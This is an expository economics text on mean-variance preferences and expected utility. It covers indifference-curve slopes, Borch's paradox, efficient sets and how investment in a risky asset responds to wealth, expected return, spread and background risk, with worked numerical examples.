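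Researchers later looked for other interpretations. *Partial derivatives, comparative risk behavior and concavity of utility functions* (2003) derives conditions that connect concavity with prudence in a general mean-standard deviation model. Lajeri-Chaherli (2016), in *On the Concavity and Quasiconcavity Properties of (σ, μ) Utility Functions*, concludes that concavity in σ and μ means that a person is "more risk vulnerable than prudent". For a prudent risk averter, concavity requires −V_σσ/V_σμ to be at least S₂. This means that as σ rises, the mean must rise at least as much to keep the harm from a further unit of σ constant as to keep marginal utility constant. This condition always holds when V comes from expected utility with a concave u, so it is a restriction only when V is assumed directly.

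### Skewness

Despite these correspondences, a two-moment function cannot respond to a change in skewness. Suppose someone has exponential utility with k = 0.02, and so absolute prudence of 0.02. For normal risks, the rule μ − 0.01σ² ranks prospects exactly as this person does. But it assigns 88 to both prospects in the prudence example, because they have the same mean and variance. The person's certainty equivalents are 91.13 for the prospect that pays 80 or 160 and 85.64 for the one that pays 40 or 120.

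## Which mean-variance functions can an expected utility maximiser have?

Economists often choose V directly, because it is easy to work with, instead of deriving it from a utility function u. The main examples in *Incomplete-market CAPM equilibria in continuous time* (2024), a model of asset prices, have the form V = f(μ) − g(σ). Chipman and Baron warned against drawing indifference curves at will, and Johnstone and Lindley find that teachers and textbook writers commonly ignore the warning. Curves that look plausible but do not come from a utility function generally imply irrational choices between some prospects.

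### Recovering the utility function

If V is expected utility, its values on the vertical axis give u, since V(0, μ) = u(μ). That u must also reproduce V everywhere else:

V(σ, μ) = E[V(0, μ + σX)].

This test is too strict if V only has to rank prospects. For fair coin tosses, the certainty equivalent under logarithmic utility is √(μ² − σ²). This fails the test because V(0, μ) = μ, which makes the right side equal μ. Its logarithm, ½·ln(μ² − σ²), has the same indifference curves and passes. An expected utility maximiser can therefore have the preferences that V represents if some increasing function of V passes the test.

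We can compare slopes without finding φ, because rescaling V doesn't change them. For a smooth u, S is approximately σ·r(μ) when σ is small, so the limit of S/σ as σ goes to zero is absolute risk aversion at wealth μ. Knowing this limit at every level of wealth determines u up to the choice of zero and unit. The slope everywhere else must then equal −E[X·u'(y)]/E[u'(y)].

Suppose an economist proposes indifference curves with slope S = σ/μ. Absolute risk aversion must then be 1/y, so u must be logarithmic. Logarithmic utility produces this slope everywhere when the seed is a fair coin. When the seed is uniform, it gives a slope of 0.445 at a mean of 104 and a standard deviation of 40, where the proposed slope is 0.385, so no expected utility maximiser has the proposed indifference curves for uniform risks.

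### A differential equation for normal risks

For a normal seed, the earlier relation W_v = ½·W_μμ provides a simpler test. In terms of σ, it is

V_σ = σ·V_μμ.

Chipman proved in 1973 that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary, provided that |u(y)| never exceeds A·e^(By²) for some positive A and B. This bound keeps expected utility finite when σ² is below 1/(2B).

With variance in place of σ, this is the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads along a rod. Utility corresponds to the initial temperature and variance to time. *Mean variance preferences and the heat equation* (Bardsley, 1993) gives a simple proof and a generalisation that does not depend on normality. Other seeds lead to other equations. For a fair coin, V is the average of u(μ + σ) and u(μ − σ), and differentiating twice gives V_σσ = V_μμ, with V_σ = 0 when σ = 0.

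If V only ranks prospects, we substitute φ(V) into the equation for normal risks and rearrange:

(V_σ/σ − V_μμ)/V_μ² = φ''(V)/φ'(V).

The left side must therefore depend only on V. For V = μ − λσ²/2, it equals the constant −λ, so φ(V) = −e^(−λV), which gives exponential utility again.

### Limits on the slope

Two properties of S are quicker to check. If utility is smooth, S is zero at σ = 0, so indifference curves start out horizontal, as Sinn notes. And if the lowest value of the seed X is −L, S stays below L, as in the earlier coin-toss example. This limit holds even if u is not concave, because raising σ by 1 and μ by L changes final wealth by L + X, which is never negative.

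| Seed | Lowest value | S must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | −1 | 1 |
| Uniform | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| Gain with probability 0.1, otherwise nothing | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Loss with probability 0.1, otherwise nothing | −3 | 3 |
| Normal | None | No limit |

The third row shows why the rule μ − σ²/2 rejects the free lottery ticket. Increasing the prize adds one third of a unit of mean per unit of σ, which is exactly the limit. But the rule's slope is σ, which exceeds ⅓ once the prize passes 1.11.

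One group of utility functions has an easily recognisable pattern of slopes. Risk tolerance is the inverse of absolute risk aversion, 1/r(y). It is linear in wealth, of the form α + βy, for logarithmic, exponential and quadratic utility. Wagener (2005), in *Linear risk tolerance and mean-variance preferences*, translates this property into a condition on S. One way to derive such a condition is to note that u'(y) is proportional to (α + βy)^(−1/β) when β is not zero, and that

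α + βy = (α + βμ) + βσX.

If α + βμ and σ are multiplied by the same number, marginal utility changes by the same factor in every state, and this factor cancels out of S. So the slope S is constant along every straight line from the point on the vertical axis where α + βμ = 0. This is the origin for logarithmic utility and the satiation point for quadratic utility. With exponential utility, β is zero and S depends only on σ. Conversely, if an expected utility maximiser's slopes follow this pattern, risk tolerance must be linear, by the approximation S ≈ σ·r(μ).

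### Testing common formulas

The formula μ − λσ²/2 has slope λσ, so absolute risk aversion must be λ at every level of wealth and u must be exponential. The certainty equivalent under exponential utility is

μ − (1/λ)·ln E[e^(−λσX)].

This equals μ − λσ²/2 for every σ only if ln E[e^(−tX)] = t²/2 for every positive t, which is true only of the standard normal distribution. Within a location-scale family, the formula therefore requires both exponential utility and a normal seed. For coin tosses with λ = 0.005, the formula approximates exponential utility well when σ is small, but its slope exceeds the limit of 1 once σ passes 200.

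*Incomplete-market CAPM equilibria in continuous time* points out that this formula and quadratic utility lead to different choices, because expected quadratic utility contains an extra term in the squared mean. The more general form f(μ) − g(σ) has slope S = g'(σ)/f'(μ). In that paper's general case, f is strictly concave, so f' falls and S rises as μ rises. By Meyer's correspondence, an expected utility maximiser with these preferences over a location-scale family would have increasing absolute risk aversion, even though the concavity of f may look like ordinary diminishing marginal utility.

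No concave u leads to the formula μ − kσ, whatever the seed. The formula's indifference curves have slope k everywhere, even at σ = 0, where a smooth u requires a slope of zero. A kink in u allows a positive slope at σ = 0, but only at the wealth level where the kink lies, and a concave function cannot have a kink at every level.

The person in the earlier example, whose marginal utility drops from 3 to 1 at a wealth of 100, comes close. For every fair coin toss with one outcome on each side of 100, S is 0.5, so μ − 0.5σ ranks those tosses correctly. If both outcomes lie on the same side of 100, the person is risk neutral and S is zero.

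For coin tosses, μ − kσ is the average outcome when the worse outcome has weight (1 + k)/2 instead of ½. If k is below 1, the function never ranks a dominated toss above the one that dominates it. But it penalises small risks too heavily. With k = 0.2, someone with a sure 100 needs an extra 0.2 in mean to accept a toss with a standard deviation of 1. With logarithmic utility, they need only about 0.005.

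The ratio (μ − t)/σ does correspond to a utility function, though an unusual one. Let utility be 1 if wealth reaches a target t and 0 if it does not. Expected utility is then the chance of reaching the target,

P(μ + σX ≥ t) = P(X ≥ −(μ − t)/σ),

and for a normal seed this rises with the ratio. With a target of 90, a normal prospect with mean 104 and standard deviation 40 has a ratio of 0.35, as does one with mean 97 and standard deviation 20. Each reaches the target with a probability of 64 per cent. No other kind of utility function is possible, because the ratio is infinite for every sure amount above t and minus infinity for every sure amount below it.

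This step function is neither smooth nor concave. Its indifference curves are straight lines from the point (0, t), with slope S = (μ − t)/σ. When μ is above the target t, S falls as σ rises, the reverse of Sinn's result for risk averters. When μ is below t, S is negative because a larger risk improves the chance of reaching the target.

If the seed has a lowest value, S is below L exactly when the worst outcome, μ − Lσ, is below the target. When the worst outcome exceeds the target, ranking by the ratio can put a dominated prospect first. For example, with t = 0, the toss between 64 and 144 has a ratio of 2.6, while the toss between 80 and 240, which dominates it, has a ratio of 2.

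The idea of minimising the chance of falling short comes from A. D. Roy's "safety first" criterion. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) adapts it to non-normal returns with a Cornish-Fisher expansion, which corrects normal approximations for skewness and higher moments. The resulting objective respects first-order dominance and equals the Sharpe ratio when returns are normal.

An investor may also care about expected wealth as well as the chance of ruin, meaning wealth below a survival level s. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, uses a theorem of Markowitz to show that utility must then equal wealth, minus a fixed penalty c if wealth is below s. Within a location-scale family,

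V(σ, μ) = μ − c·P(μ + σX < s).

These indifference curves cannot stay convex for large risks, although Arzac argues that they are convex for normal assets with means above s. When the mean is above s, the probability of ruin is below ½, so the investor never needs more than c/2 of extra mean to accept the risk. If s is 90 and c is 10, the curve that starts at a sure 100 rises to 102.64, 103.66 and 104.29 at standard deviations of 20, 40 and 80. It never reaches 105, so it must eventually flatten.

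### Borch's paradox

Borch's argument that mean-variance indifference curves cannot exist shows what goes wrong when someone applies one set of curves to distributions of every shape. Suppose a person claims to be indifferent between any two prospects located at (σ, μ) = (1, 1) and (3, 2). Borch's formulas produce one prospect for each point:

| | Payoff with probability 0.8 | Payoff with probability 0.2 | Mean | Standard deviation |
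|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prospect | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Second prospect | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

The second prospect dominates the first, so nobody who wants more money is indifferent between them. The same construction works for any two points that differ in both mean and standard deviation.

The formulas have a simple geometric meaning. The straight line through (1, 1) and (3, 2) has slope 0.5 and meets the vertical axis at 0.5, the payoff that the two prospects share. Both prospects also have the same seed, which is −0.5 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. The seed's lowest value is minus the slope of the line, as it always is in Borch's method when the riskier point has the higher mean.

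Within that family, S is always below 0.5. An indifference curve through both points would need an average slope of 0.5, so no expected utility maximiser has such a curve. The paradox cannot arise if the curves come from a utility function and apply only to prospects of this shape.

If the risks are normal, someone with exponential utility and k = 0.25 is indifferent between the same two points, because the certainty equivalents are 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 and 2 − 0.125·9 = 0.875. The same person values Borch's two prospects, which have the same means and variances as these normal risks, at 0.89 and 1.24, so the indifference curve for normal risks does not apply to them.

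Johnstone and Lindley similarly interpret Borch to mean that nobody can reasonably be indifferent between all pairs of prospects with the specified means and variances, but someone may be indifferent between particular pairs. They also point out that Borch's formulas are one of two solutions. In the other solution for this example, after correcting a sign in their last equation, both prospects pay 1.25 with probability 16/17, and otherwise the first pays −3 and the second pays 14. The second again dominates. These prospects have mirror-image shapes, so they don't belong to one location-scale family.

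Levy and Sarnat replied to Borch in 1969 that a risk averter can be indifferent between two prospects only if the riskier one has the higher mean, but that a higher mean does not guarantee indifference. They recommended removing all dominated prospects before comparing the rest by mean and variance.

Borch's construction still implies that anyone who ranks every conceivable prospect by mean and variance, and who respects dominance, must always choose the higher mean and can use variance only to break ties. For example, one prospect with mean 101 and standard deviation 1,000 pays 1,000,101 with a probability of one in 1,000,001 and 100 otherwise. It never pays less than 100 and sometimes pays more, so it dominates a sure 100. Similar pairs exist for any two different means.

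Johnstone and Lindley derive a related impossibility result from axioms. They assume that a prospect's merit rises continuously with μ and falls continuously with σ, and that a large enough increase in μ can compensate for any increase in σ. They also use a consequence of the independence axiom, which implies that the indifference curves are arcs of circles, as shown earlier.

For someone indifferent between a sure 100 and a prospect with a standard deviation of 40 and a mean of 104, the circle is centred at a mean of 302 and has a radius of 202. No mean is high enough to compensate this person for a standard deviation above 202, so they would prefer a sure 100 to equal chances of 1,000 and 2,000. Johnstone and Lindley restrict the available prospects to avoid this contradiction.

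### Efficient prospects that nobody chooses

In a 1989 comment on Meyer's article, Haim Levy asked which mean-variance efficient prospects in a location-scale family an expected utility maximiser might choose. His condition is that when one prospect has both a higher mean and a higher standard deviation σ than another, the extra mean per unit of extra σ must be below L for neither to dominate the other.

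A prospect spread evenly between 2 and 4 has a mean 1.5 higher and a standard deviation 0.29 higher than one spread evenly between 1 and 2. The ratio of these differences is 5.2, far above the uniform limit of 1.73. Both prospects are efficient, even though the first always pays at least 2, which is the most the second can pay.

Wong reports that Meyer, in reply, described Levy's result as an application of the general principle that no one chooses from parts of the efficient set that are too steep. By the same principle, no one chooses from parts that are flatter than the flattest possible indifference curve. For risk averters facing fair coin tosses, the slope of an indifference curve must lie between 0 and 1. With normal risks, no part is too steep, because the slope under exponential utility is kσ, which can take any positive value.

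Wong's 2006 article gives several counterexamples to Levy's conditions. One has the same structure as the pair of uniform prospects above, which are both efficient although Levy's inequality fails. Whether this refutes Levy depends on the wording of his proposition. The proposition concerns prospects that are efficient "for all nondecreasing preferences", and if this means that neither dominates the other, the example supports it.

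In a more telling counterexample, a prospect spread evenly between 2 and 3 dominates one spread evenly between 1 and 3, but the pair satisfies Levy's first inequality. The inequality therefore rules out dominance only if the riskier prospect also has the higher mean. Wong adds that Levy's formulas divide by zero when two prospects have the same standard deviation.

Wong also compares the prospects that different groups might choose. Risk averters choose only from the mean-variance efficient set, and when the seed has a lowest value, they may never choose some of the prospects in it. People who want more money but may like risk can choose prospects outside the set, such as the riskier of two prospects with equal means.

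The steep parts matter more for a list of separate projects than for Tobin's choice between cash and one risky asset. In Tobin's model, the line of available choices reaches the limit L only if the asset's worst return is at least the safe rate. If the safe rate is 2 per cent and the asset has coin-toss returns with a standard deviation of 30 per cent, its mean return would have to be at least 32 per cent. Investors could then borrow at the safe rate and buy the asset with no risk of loss, an opportunity that would not last long in a competitive market.

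## How does risk-taking respond to wealth, expected return and spread?

The slope S of an indifference curve also determines how much risk a person takes. The simplest case is Tobin's choice between one safe and one risky asset, where expected utility and mean-variance analysis lead to the same choice.

### The best amount of risk

Let w be the final wealth of someone who keeps everything in the safe asset, and let α be the amount they invest in the risky one. The excess return R is the risky return minus the safe rate. It has mean m, which is positive, and standard deviation s. Final wealth is

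y = w + αR,

with mean μ = w + αm and standard deviation σ = αs. The available choices again lie on a straight line, which starts at w on the vertical axis and has slope m/s.

The investor maximises V(αs, w + αm). The derivative with respect to α is

mV_μ + sV_σ = V_μ·(m − sS),

which is zero where

S(σ, μ) = m/s.

This is the point where the line touches an indifference curve. Expected utility gives the same condition. Its first-order condition is E[u'(y)·R] = 0, and substituting R = m + sX and dividing by s gives the identity E[u'(y)·(X + S)] = 0, where S = m/s.

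For a maximum, m − sS must fall as α rises. Its derivative is −s·(sS_σ + mS_μ), and since m = sS at the optimum, this equals −s²C, where

C = S_σ + S·S_μ.

C measures the convexity of the indifference curve and is positive for every risk averter, so the second-order condition always holds.

If utility is smooth, indifference curves are flat at σ = 0, while the line slopes upward. Every risk averter therefore invests something in an asset with a positive expected excess return, however small that return is.

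### Three responses

To find how α responds to a change in w, m or s, we differentiate the condition m − sS(αs, w + αm) = 0. The derivative of the left side with respect to α is −s²C, and the other term is its derivative with respect to the parameter that changes.

**Wealth.** A rise in w changes the left side by −sS_μ, so

dα/dw = −S_μ/(sC).

As wealth rises, the investor buys more of the risky asset if and only if S falls as μ rises. This condition is the mean-variance form of decreasing absolute risk aversion. Extra wealth moves the line straight up without changing its slope. Under this condition, the indifference curves are flatter higher up, so the point of tangency moves to the right.

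**Expected return.** A rise in m has a direct effect of 1 and also raises μ by α, so

dα/dm = (1 − σS_μ)/(s²C).

At the optimum αm = σS, so σ = (μ − w)/S. The investor therefore never buys less when m rises if

S_μ·(μ − w)/S ≤ 1.

The left side is an elasticity. It is the percentage by which S rises when the expected gain from the risky asset, μ − w, rises by one per cent.

The response to m has two parts, which correspond to the income and substitution effects that Meyer and Robison separate in mean-variance models:

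dα/dm = 1/(s²C) + α·dα/dw.

The first term is always positive because the asset now pays more for each unit of risk. The second term arises because a higher return on the existing holding makes the investor richer, and it is negative only if absolute risk aversion increases with wealth.

**Spread.** A rise in s gives

dα/ds = −(S + σS_σ)/(s²C),

so the investor never buys more if

σS_σ/S ≥ −1.

According to Guo and colleagues, this condition first appeared in Battermann, Broll and Wahl (2002) and Broll, Wahl and Wong (2006).

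*Multiple Risks and Mean-Variance Preferences* (Eichner and Wagener, 2009) characterises these responses in a more general problem that includes a background risk. Guo and colleagues give a version in which the condition for expected return has μ in place of μ − w. The two conditions are the same if w is zero. If w is positive and there is only one risk, the condition with μ is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

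Decreasing absolute risk aversion determines the signs of all three responses. It makes S_μ negative, so α rises with w and with m. It also makes S_σ positive, as Sinn proved, so α falls with s. Wagener (2003) likewise concludes that this assumption alone is enough for several plausible predictions, although those about changes in background risk require stronger assumptions. Under constant absolute risk aversion, α still rises with m and falls with s, but it does not depend on w.

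The condition for spread is weaker than the condition for expected return. If m and s both double, the line of available choices stays where it was. The investor chooses the same σ and reaches it with half the investment. In general, multiplying m and s by t divides α by t, and differentiating this relation at t = 1 gives

m·dα/dm + s·dα/ds = −α.

A risk-averse investor who buys more of the risky asset when its expected return rises must buy less when its spread rises. An investor would buy more when the spread rises only if a one per cent rise in the expected return, m, reduced the amount bought, α, by more than one per cent.

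### Worked numbers

With logarithmic utility and a fair coin, S = σ/μ. The optimum condition is αs/(w + αm) = m/s, and solving it gives

α = wm/(s² − m²).

This requires s to be greater than m, since otherwise the risky asset could never return less than the safe one. If w = 100, m = 0.05 and s = 0.25, the risky asset returns 30 per cent more or 20 per cent less than the safe one. The investor puts 83.3 into it, which gives σ = 20.8 and μ = 104.2.

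The table compares this investor with two others whose absolute risk aversion at wealth 100 is also 0.01. One has exponential utility and faces normal returns, so S = kσ and α = m/(ks²). The other has quadratic utility with satiation point 200, so S = σ/(200 − μ) and α = m(200 − w)/(s² + m²) for any distribution of returns.

| | Logarithmic, fair coin | Exponential, normal | Quadratic, any shape |
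|---|---|---|---|
| w = 100, m = 0.05, s = 0.25 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 76.9 |
| m rises to 0.06 | 101.9 | 96.0 | 90.8 |
| s rises to 0.30 | 57.1 | 55.6 | 54.1 |
| w rises to 120 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 61.5 |

The three investors each respond differently to wealth but similarly to the return and the spread, because the wealth effect of a higher return is small. For the logarithmic investor, dα/dm is about 1,806 at the starting point, or 18 for each percentage point of return, and the wealth effect accounts for only 0.7 of those 18. For the quadratic investor, the wealth effect is negative but far too small to outweigh the direct effect of the higher return.

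A rise in spread affects the holding in two ways. When s rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the reward per unit of risk falls, so the logarithmic investor reduces σ from 20.8 to 17.1. Each unit of the asset also carries more risk, so even an investor who kept σ at 20.8 would have to cut the holding to 69.4.

The share of wealth at risk, α/w, depends on relative risk aversion instead. If w is multiplied by t, the line starts t times as high with the same slope. The old choice, scaled up by t, is still a point of tangency if S is constant along rays from the origin. So as wealth grows, α/w stays constant if relative risk aversion is constant, falls if it increases with wealth and rises if it decreases. The logarithmic investor puts 83.3 per cent of w at risk at both levels of wealth, while the exponential investor's share falls from 80 to 67 per cent.

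Both elasticity conditions can fail when absolute risk aversion increases. For quadratic utility the first elasticity is m²/s², so once m exceeds s, the investor buys less as m rises. Suppose an asset's excess return is +100 per cent with probability 0.95 and −100 per cent otherwise, which gives m = 0.9 and s = 0.44. The quadratic investor with w = 100 buys 90. If both possible returns rise by 5 percentage points, the holding falls to 87.0, even though wealth always stays below the satiation point.

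Cases where a rise in spread increases the holding are harder to construct, but the earlier example of a person with a debt of 94 is one. With w = 90.31, that person holds one unit of an asset that gains 17.69 or 4.69 or loses 10.31, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Stretching these payoffs by a fifth around their mean raises the holding, but only to 1.014 units. This result requires a person who is risk neutral up to the debt and strongly risk averse above it.

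### A higher safe rate

A change in the safe rate affects both w and m. Let W be initial wealth and i the safe rate, so that w = W(1 + i). A rise in i increases w by W per unit and reduces m one for one, which gives

dα/di = (W − α)·dα/dw − 1/(s²C).

The wealth effect now applies to the amount in the safe asset, W − α. If the investor does not borrow and absolute risk aversion is constant or increasing, neither term raises α, and α falls. If absolute risk aversion is decreasing, the two terms have opposite effects on α.

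Fishburn and Porter (1976), in *Optimal Portfolios with One Safe and One Risky Asset*, show that a higher safe rate also increases the safe holding if relative risk aversion never exceeds one. Otherwise, some investors do best by holding less of the safe asset when its return rises. With logarithmic utility, the opposing wealth effect hardly matters. If i starts at zero, the investor in the table reduces α by about 17 for each percentage point added to the safe rate, and the wealth effect offsets less than 0.2 of the reduction.

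### When the return distribution changes shape

The results for m and s apply when the same amount is added to every possible return or when all returns are stretched around their mean. Work on expected utility theory usually considers wider classes of change, such as any first-order improvement or any mean-preserving spread. For these, decreasing absolute risk aversion is not enough to determine how risk-taking responds.

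To see why, consider the marginal benefit of investing, E[R·u'(w + αR)]. Each state contributes R·u'(y), weighted by its probability. If the return in one state improves, that state's contribution changes at the rate

u'(y)·[1 − (y − w)·r(y)].

A higher return in one state makes each unit of the asset worth more in that state, but it also makes the investor richer there, which lowers the value of further money. The first effect is at least as large as the second if (y − w)·r(y), the partial relative risk aversion of the amount gained, is at most 1. If this holds in every state, every first-order improvement raises the holding or leaves it unchanged.

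Fishburn and Porter reach the same bound in a different form. They require that relative risk aversion never exceed one plus the product of the gross safe return and absolute risk aversion. With an initial capital of one unit, w is the gross safe return, so the condition is y·r(y) ≤ 1 + w·r(y). Relative risk aversion of at most one is therefore sufficient, though stricter than necessary when the other asset is safe. Hadar and Seo (1990), in *The Effects of Shifts in a Return Distribution on Optimal Portfolios*, find necessary and sufficient restrictions on utility when both assets are risky. *The Demand for a Risky Asset*, which generalises Fishburn and Porter's analysis to second- and third-degree dominance, shows that many common utility functions do not guarantee increasing demand.

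A similar calculation covers mean-preserving spreads. Such a spread lowers the marginal benefit of investing if R·u'(w + αR) is concave in R. Its second derivative is

α·u''(y)·[2 − (y − w)·p(y)],

where p is absolute prudence. The function is concave if (y − w)·p(y), or partial relative prudence, is at most 2. For a prudent person with positive w, relative prudence of at most 2 guarantees this. Eichner and Wagener (2004), in *Relative risk aversion, relative prudence and comparative statics under uncertainty*, translate these two bounds, relative risk aversion below one and relative prudence below two, into mean-variance terms. Logarithmic utility lies exactly on both limits, with relative risk aversion 1 and relative prudence 2.

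An investor with constant relative risk aversion of 3 violates the first bound when final wealth exceeds 1.5w. Suppose w = 100 and a risky asset is equally likely to lose 20 per cent or gain 80 per cent relative to the safe one. The investor puts 52.6 into the risky asset. If the gain rises to 200 per cent and the loss stays the same, everyone who wants more money prefers the new asset, yet the investor puts only 47.5 into it.

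The improvement raises m from 0.3 to 0.9 and s from 0.5 to 1.1. The wider spread alone would cut the holding from 52.6 to 8.7, and the higher mean brings it back only to 47.5. Absolute risk aversion is decreasing and both assets belong to the fair-coin family, so the predictions for m and s apply. The result is consistent with them because decreasing absolute risk aversion determines the sign of each effect but not the sign of their sum.

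Mean-preserving spreads can also have the opposite effect to a rise in s. Suppose an investor has exponential utility with k = 0.05, and a speculative asset loses 10 per cent or gains 200 per cent with equal chances. The investor buys 28.5. If the gain of 200 per cent is replaced by equal chances of 100 and 300 per cent, the asset becomes riskier in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense, but the investor increases the holding to 31.5. At a gain of 200 per cent, partial relative prudence is about 2.85, well above the bound. The spread creates a state with a gain of only 100 per cent, in which the investor values extra money much more.

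Both examples involve very large gains. For the exponential investor in the table, who holds 80 and has k = 0.01, partial relative risk aversion exceeds 1 only at excess returns above 125 per cent. Ordinary shares rarely earn such returns in a year, so the predictions fail less often than the conditions that guarantee them.

### Why changes in location and scale are easier to sign

A rise in m improves the return by the same amount in every state. Its effect therefore depends only on the average of 1 − (y − w)·r(y), with marginal utility as the weight, and not on its sign in each state. At the optimum X + S equals R/s, and the earlier formula for S_μ becomes

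σS_μ = E[(y − w)·r(y)·u'(y)]/E[u'(y)].

The elasticity in the condition for expected return is therefore a weighted average of partial relative risk aversion. The condition requires only that this average be at most 1, but to guarantee the result for every first-order improvement, partial relative risk aversion must be at most 1 at each outcome.

Under decreasing absolute risk aversion, the average cannot even be positive, because S falls as μ rises. The large gains that violate the bound matter little here, because marginal utility is low at those gains.

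For a rise in s, the relevant quantity is the average of X times the same expression:

E[X·u'(y)·(1 − (y − w)·r(y))].

This expectation must not be positive. If partial relative prudence never exceeds 2, the factor multiplying X falls as X rises. Because X has mean zero, the expectation is then zero or negative. The bound is again sufficient but not necessary.

Several papers go further and treat the elasticity conditions as equivalent to the bounds. Eichner and Wagener (2014), in *Insurance demand and first-order risk increases under (μ,σ)-preferences revisited*, treat a condition on the elasticity of S with respect to expected wealth as equivalent to partial relative risk aversion below one. Eichner and Wagener (2004), in *Insurance demand, the elasticity of risk aversion, and relative prudence*, equate the condition on σS_σ/S with the bound on relative prudence that governs mean-preserving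 contractions. Guo and colleagues repeat both equivalences in their survey.

The bounds on partial relative risk aversion and partial relative prudence imply the elasticity conditions for the one-risk problem here, but the converse is false. Exponential utility is a counterexample if the stakes are unlimited. S does not depend on μ, so its elasticity with respect to expected wealth is zero, and S rises with σ, so both elasticity conditions hold for every seed variable. But partial relative risk aversion and partial relative prudence both equal k·(y − w), which exceeds any bound when the gain is large enough. Predicting the effect of a higher mean or a wider spread therefore requires weaker assumptions than predicting the effect of every improvement or every spread.

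### Changes to which everyone responds alike

Ormiston and Schlee (2001), in *Mean-Variance Preferences and Investor Behaviour*, prove that only one kind of change in the return makes every risk-averse mean-variance investor buy more of the risky asset. The mean excess return and the standard deviation of the return must fall by the same percentage.

Sufficiency follows from the scaling argument above. If m and s both halve, every investor doubles the holding. The logarithmic investor in the table raises the holding from 83.3 to 166.7. Nobody is better or worse off, and the larger purchases do not mean the asset has become more attractive.

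The diagram shows why the condition is necessary. If the ratio m/s changes, the new line meets the old one only at σ = 0. Take the investor's old choice on the old line and any point on the new line with a much smaller σ. Neither line passes through the other's chosen point, so some set of upward-sloping, convex indifference curves is tangent to both lines at those points. An investor with these curves buys less after the change. If m/s stays the same, so does the chosen σ, and α rises only if s falls.

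Some of the investors in this argument have indifference curves that no utility function could produce. Suppose an asset that gains 30 or loses 20 per cent with equal chances improves so that it loses only 10 per cent. Every expected utility maximiser who is risk averse buys at least as much as before, since the state with the loss now counts less against investing. In mean-variance terms, m has risen from 0.05 to 0.10 and s has fallen from 0.25 to 0.20, which is not an equal percentage fall in both. Consider, however, someone with w = 100 who maximises

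V = −e^(−(μ − 100)) − bσ²,

where b is about 0.00009. This function rises with the mean, falls with σ and is concave. Its maximiser holds 80 of the original asset and only 55 of the improved one. Expected utility rules out such behaviour for coin-toss returns, so the set of changes with a unanimous effect is larger for expected utility maximisers than for everyone with mean-variance preferences. *Defining Bad News* characterises exactly which changes reduce demand for every strictly risk-averse expected utility maximiser, and which of them also make every such investor worse off.

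Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Statics for the Subjective*, sets a still stricter requirement: the change must lower the chosen action for every concave utility function and every belief about how likely the states are. For a risky asset, this holds if losses grow by at least as large a percentage as gains. If gains grow by 10 per cent and losses by 20 per cent, for example, the 10 per cent increase common to both reduces every holding in proportion, and the extra loss reduces it further.

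Whitmeyer also derives a necessary condition by comparing pairs of states. Leaving aside actions that another action beats in both states, all but the most cautious action must pay no more than before in the worse state, and all but the boldest must pay no less in the better state. A gift of wealth fails this condition because it raises every payoff in both states, and a uniform rise in the asset's return fails it too. Neither change has a predictable effect on risk-taking without some restriction on utility or beliefs. The quadratic investor, for example, buys less of the asset in both cases. Both effects would have a definite sign under decreasing absolute risk aversion, which Whitmeyer does not assume.

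The formulas in terms of S need only convex indifference curves, so they also apply to mean-variance investors who do not maximise expected utility. For other departures from expected utility, the effect of wealth is harder to predict. Raymond and Song (2026), in *Risk and Monotone Comparative Statics Without Independence*, use local utility functions, which approximate a person's preferences for small changes around a given distribution. They show that checking whether each local utility function has decreasing absolute risk aversion is not enough, because extra wealth also changes the distribution around which the approximation applies.

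Under mean-variance preferences, a small change in probabilities matters only through its effect on the mean and the variance, so the local utility function is always quadratic and its absolute risk aversion increases with wealth. But a richer investor still buys more of the risky asset if S, the slope of the indifference curves, falls as μ rises.

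## How does a risk that cannot be avoided change risk-taking?

The investor in the previous section bore only the risk they chose. Most people also face risks to their wages, health or home that they cannot fully sell or insure. Risk aversion alone does not guarantee that someone with such a background risk will hold fewer shares than they would without it.

### The condition on S/σ

Add a background risk B to the earlier problem, so that final wealth is

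y = w + αR + B.

As before, α is the amount in the risky asset, whose excess return R has mean m and standard deviation s. B is independent of R and has standard deviation σ_B. Its mean is zero, because w already includes any income expected from it. Then

μ = w + αm and σ² = α²s² + σ_B².

As shown earlier, expected utility takes the form V(σ, μ) here only if R and B are normal. But the next result applies to any mean-variance investor with convex indifference curves.

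An extra unit of the asset now raises σ by αs²/σ. At the best holding, the mean it adds just compensates for this, so m = S·αs²/σ, or

α·(S/σ) = m/s².

A larger σ_B raises σ and leaves μ unchanged. If S/σ rises with σ, the left side becomes too large at the old holding. The second-order condition makes the left side increase with α, so the investor buys less. If S/σ falls with σ, the investor buys more. Eichner and Wagener introduced the name variance vulnerability in 2003 for the case in which the investor buys less. Differentiating S/σ turns the condition into an elasticity:

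σS_σ/S ≥ 1.

The bound was only −1 for a larger spread in the asset itself. An investor can offset that spread by holding less of the asset, but has no such control over B. A higher mean of B has the same effect as extra wealth, so it raises α if and only if S falls as μ rises.

The condition requires more than greater risk aversion, meaning a steeper indifference curve. Guo and colleagues stress that S can rise without any fall in risk-taking. A background risk also reduces the asset's effect on total risk. If the holding has a standard deviation of 30 and nothing else is risky, raising that standard deviation by 1 raises σ by 1. With an independent background risk of 40, σ is 50 and the same increase raises σ by only 0.6. To offset this smaller effect, S must rise at least in proportion to σ.

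### Normal risks

For a normal seed, E[X·u'(y)] equals σ·E[u''(y)], as shown earlier, so the formula for the slope becomes

S/σ = −E[u''(y)]/E[u'(y)].

This ratio is a measure of absolute risk aversion. Someone who bears B evaluates other risks that are independent of B with the derived utility function E[u(x + B)], whose absolute risk aversion at x is −E[u''(x + B)]/E[u'(x + B)]. If B raises this at every x, the person is more risk averse in Pratt's sense and takes less risk. The apparent paradox arises only when risk aversion is measured by S rather than S/σ.

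Under exponential utility the ratio is always k. The investor with k = 0.01 who held 80 of the asset in the previous section still holds 80, however large the background risk. Background risk also leaves the holding unchanged under quadratic utility, because u'' is constant and E[u'] depends only on mean wealth.

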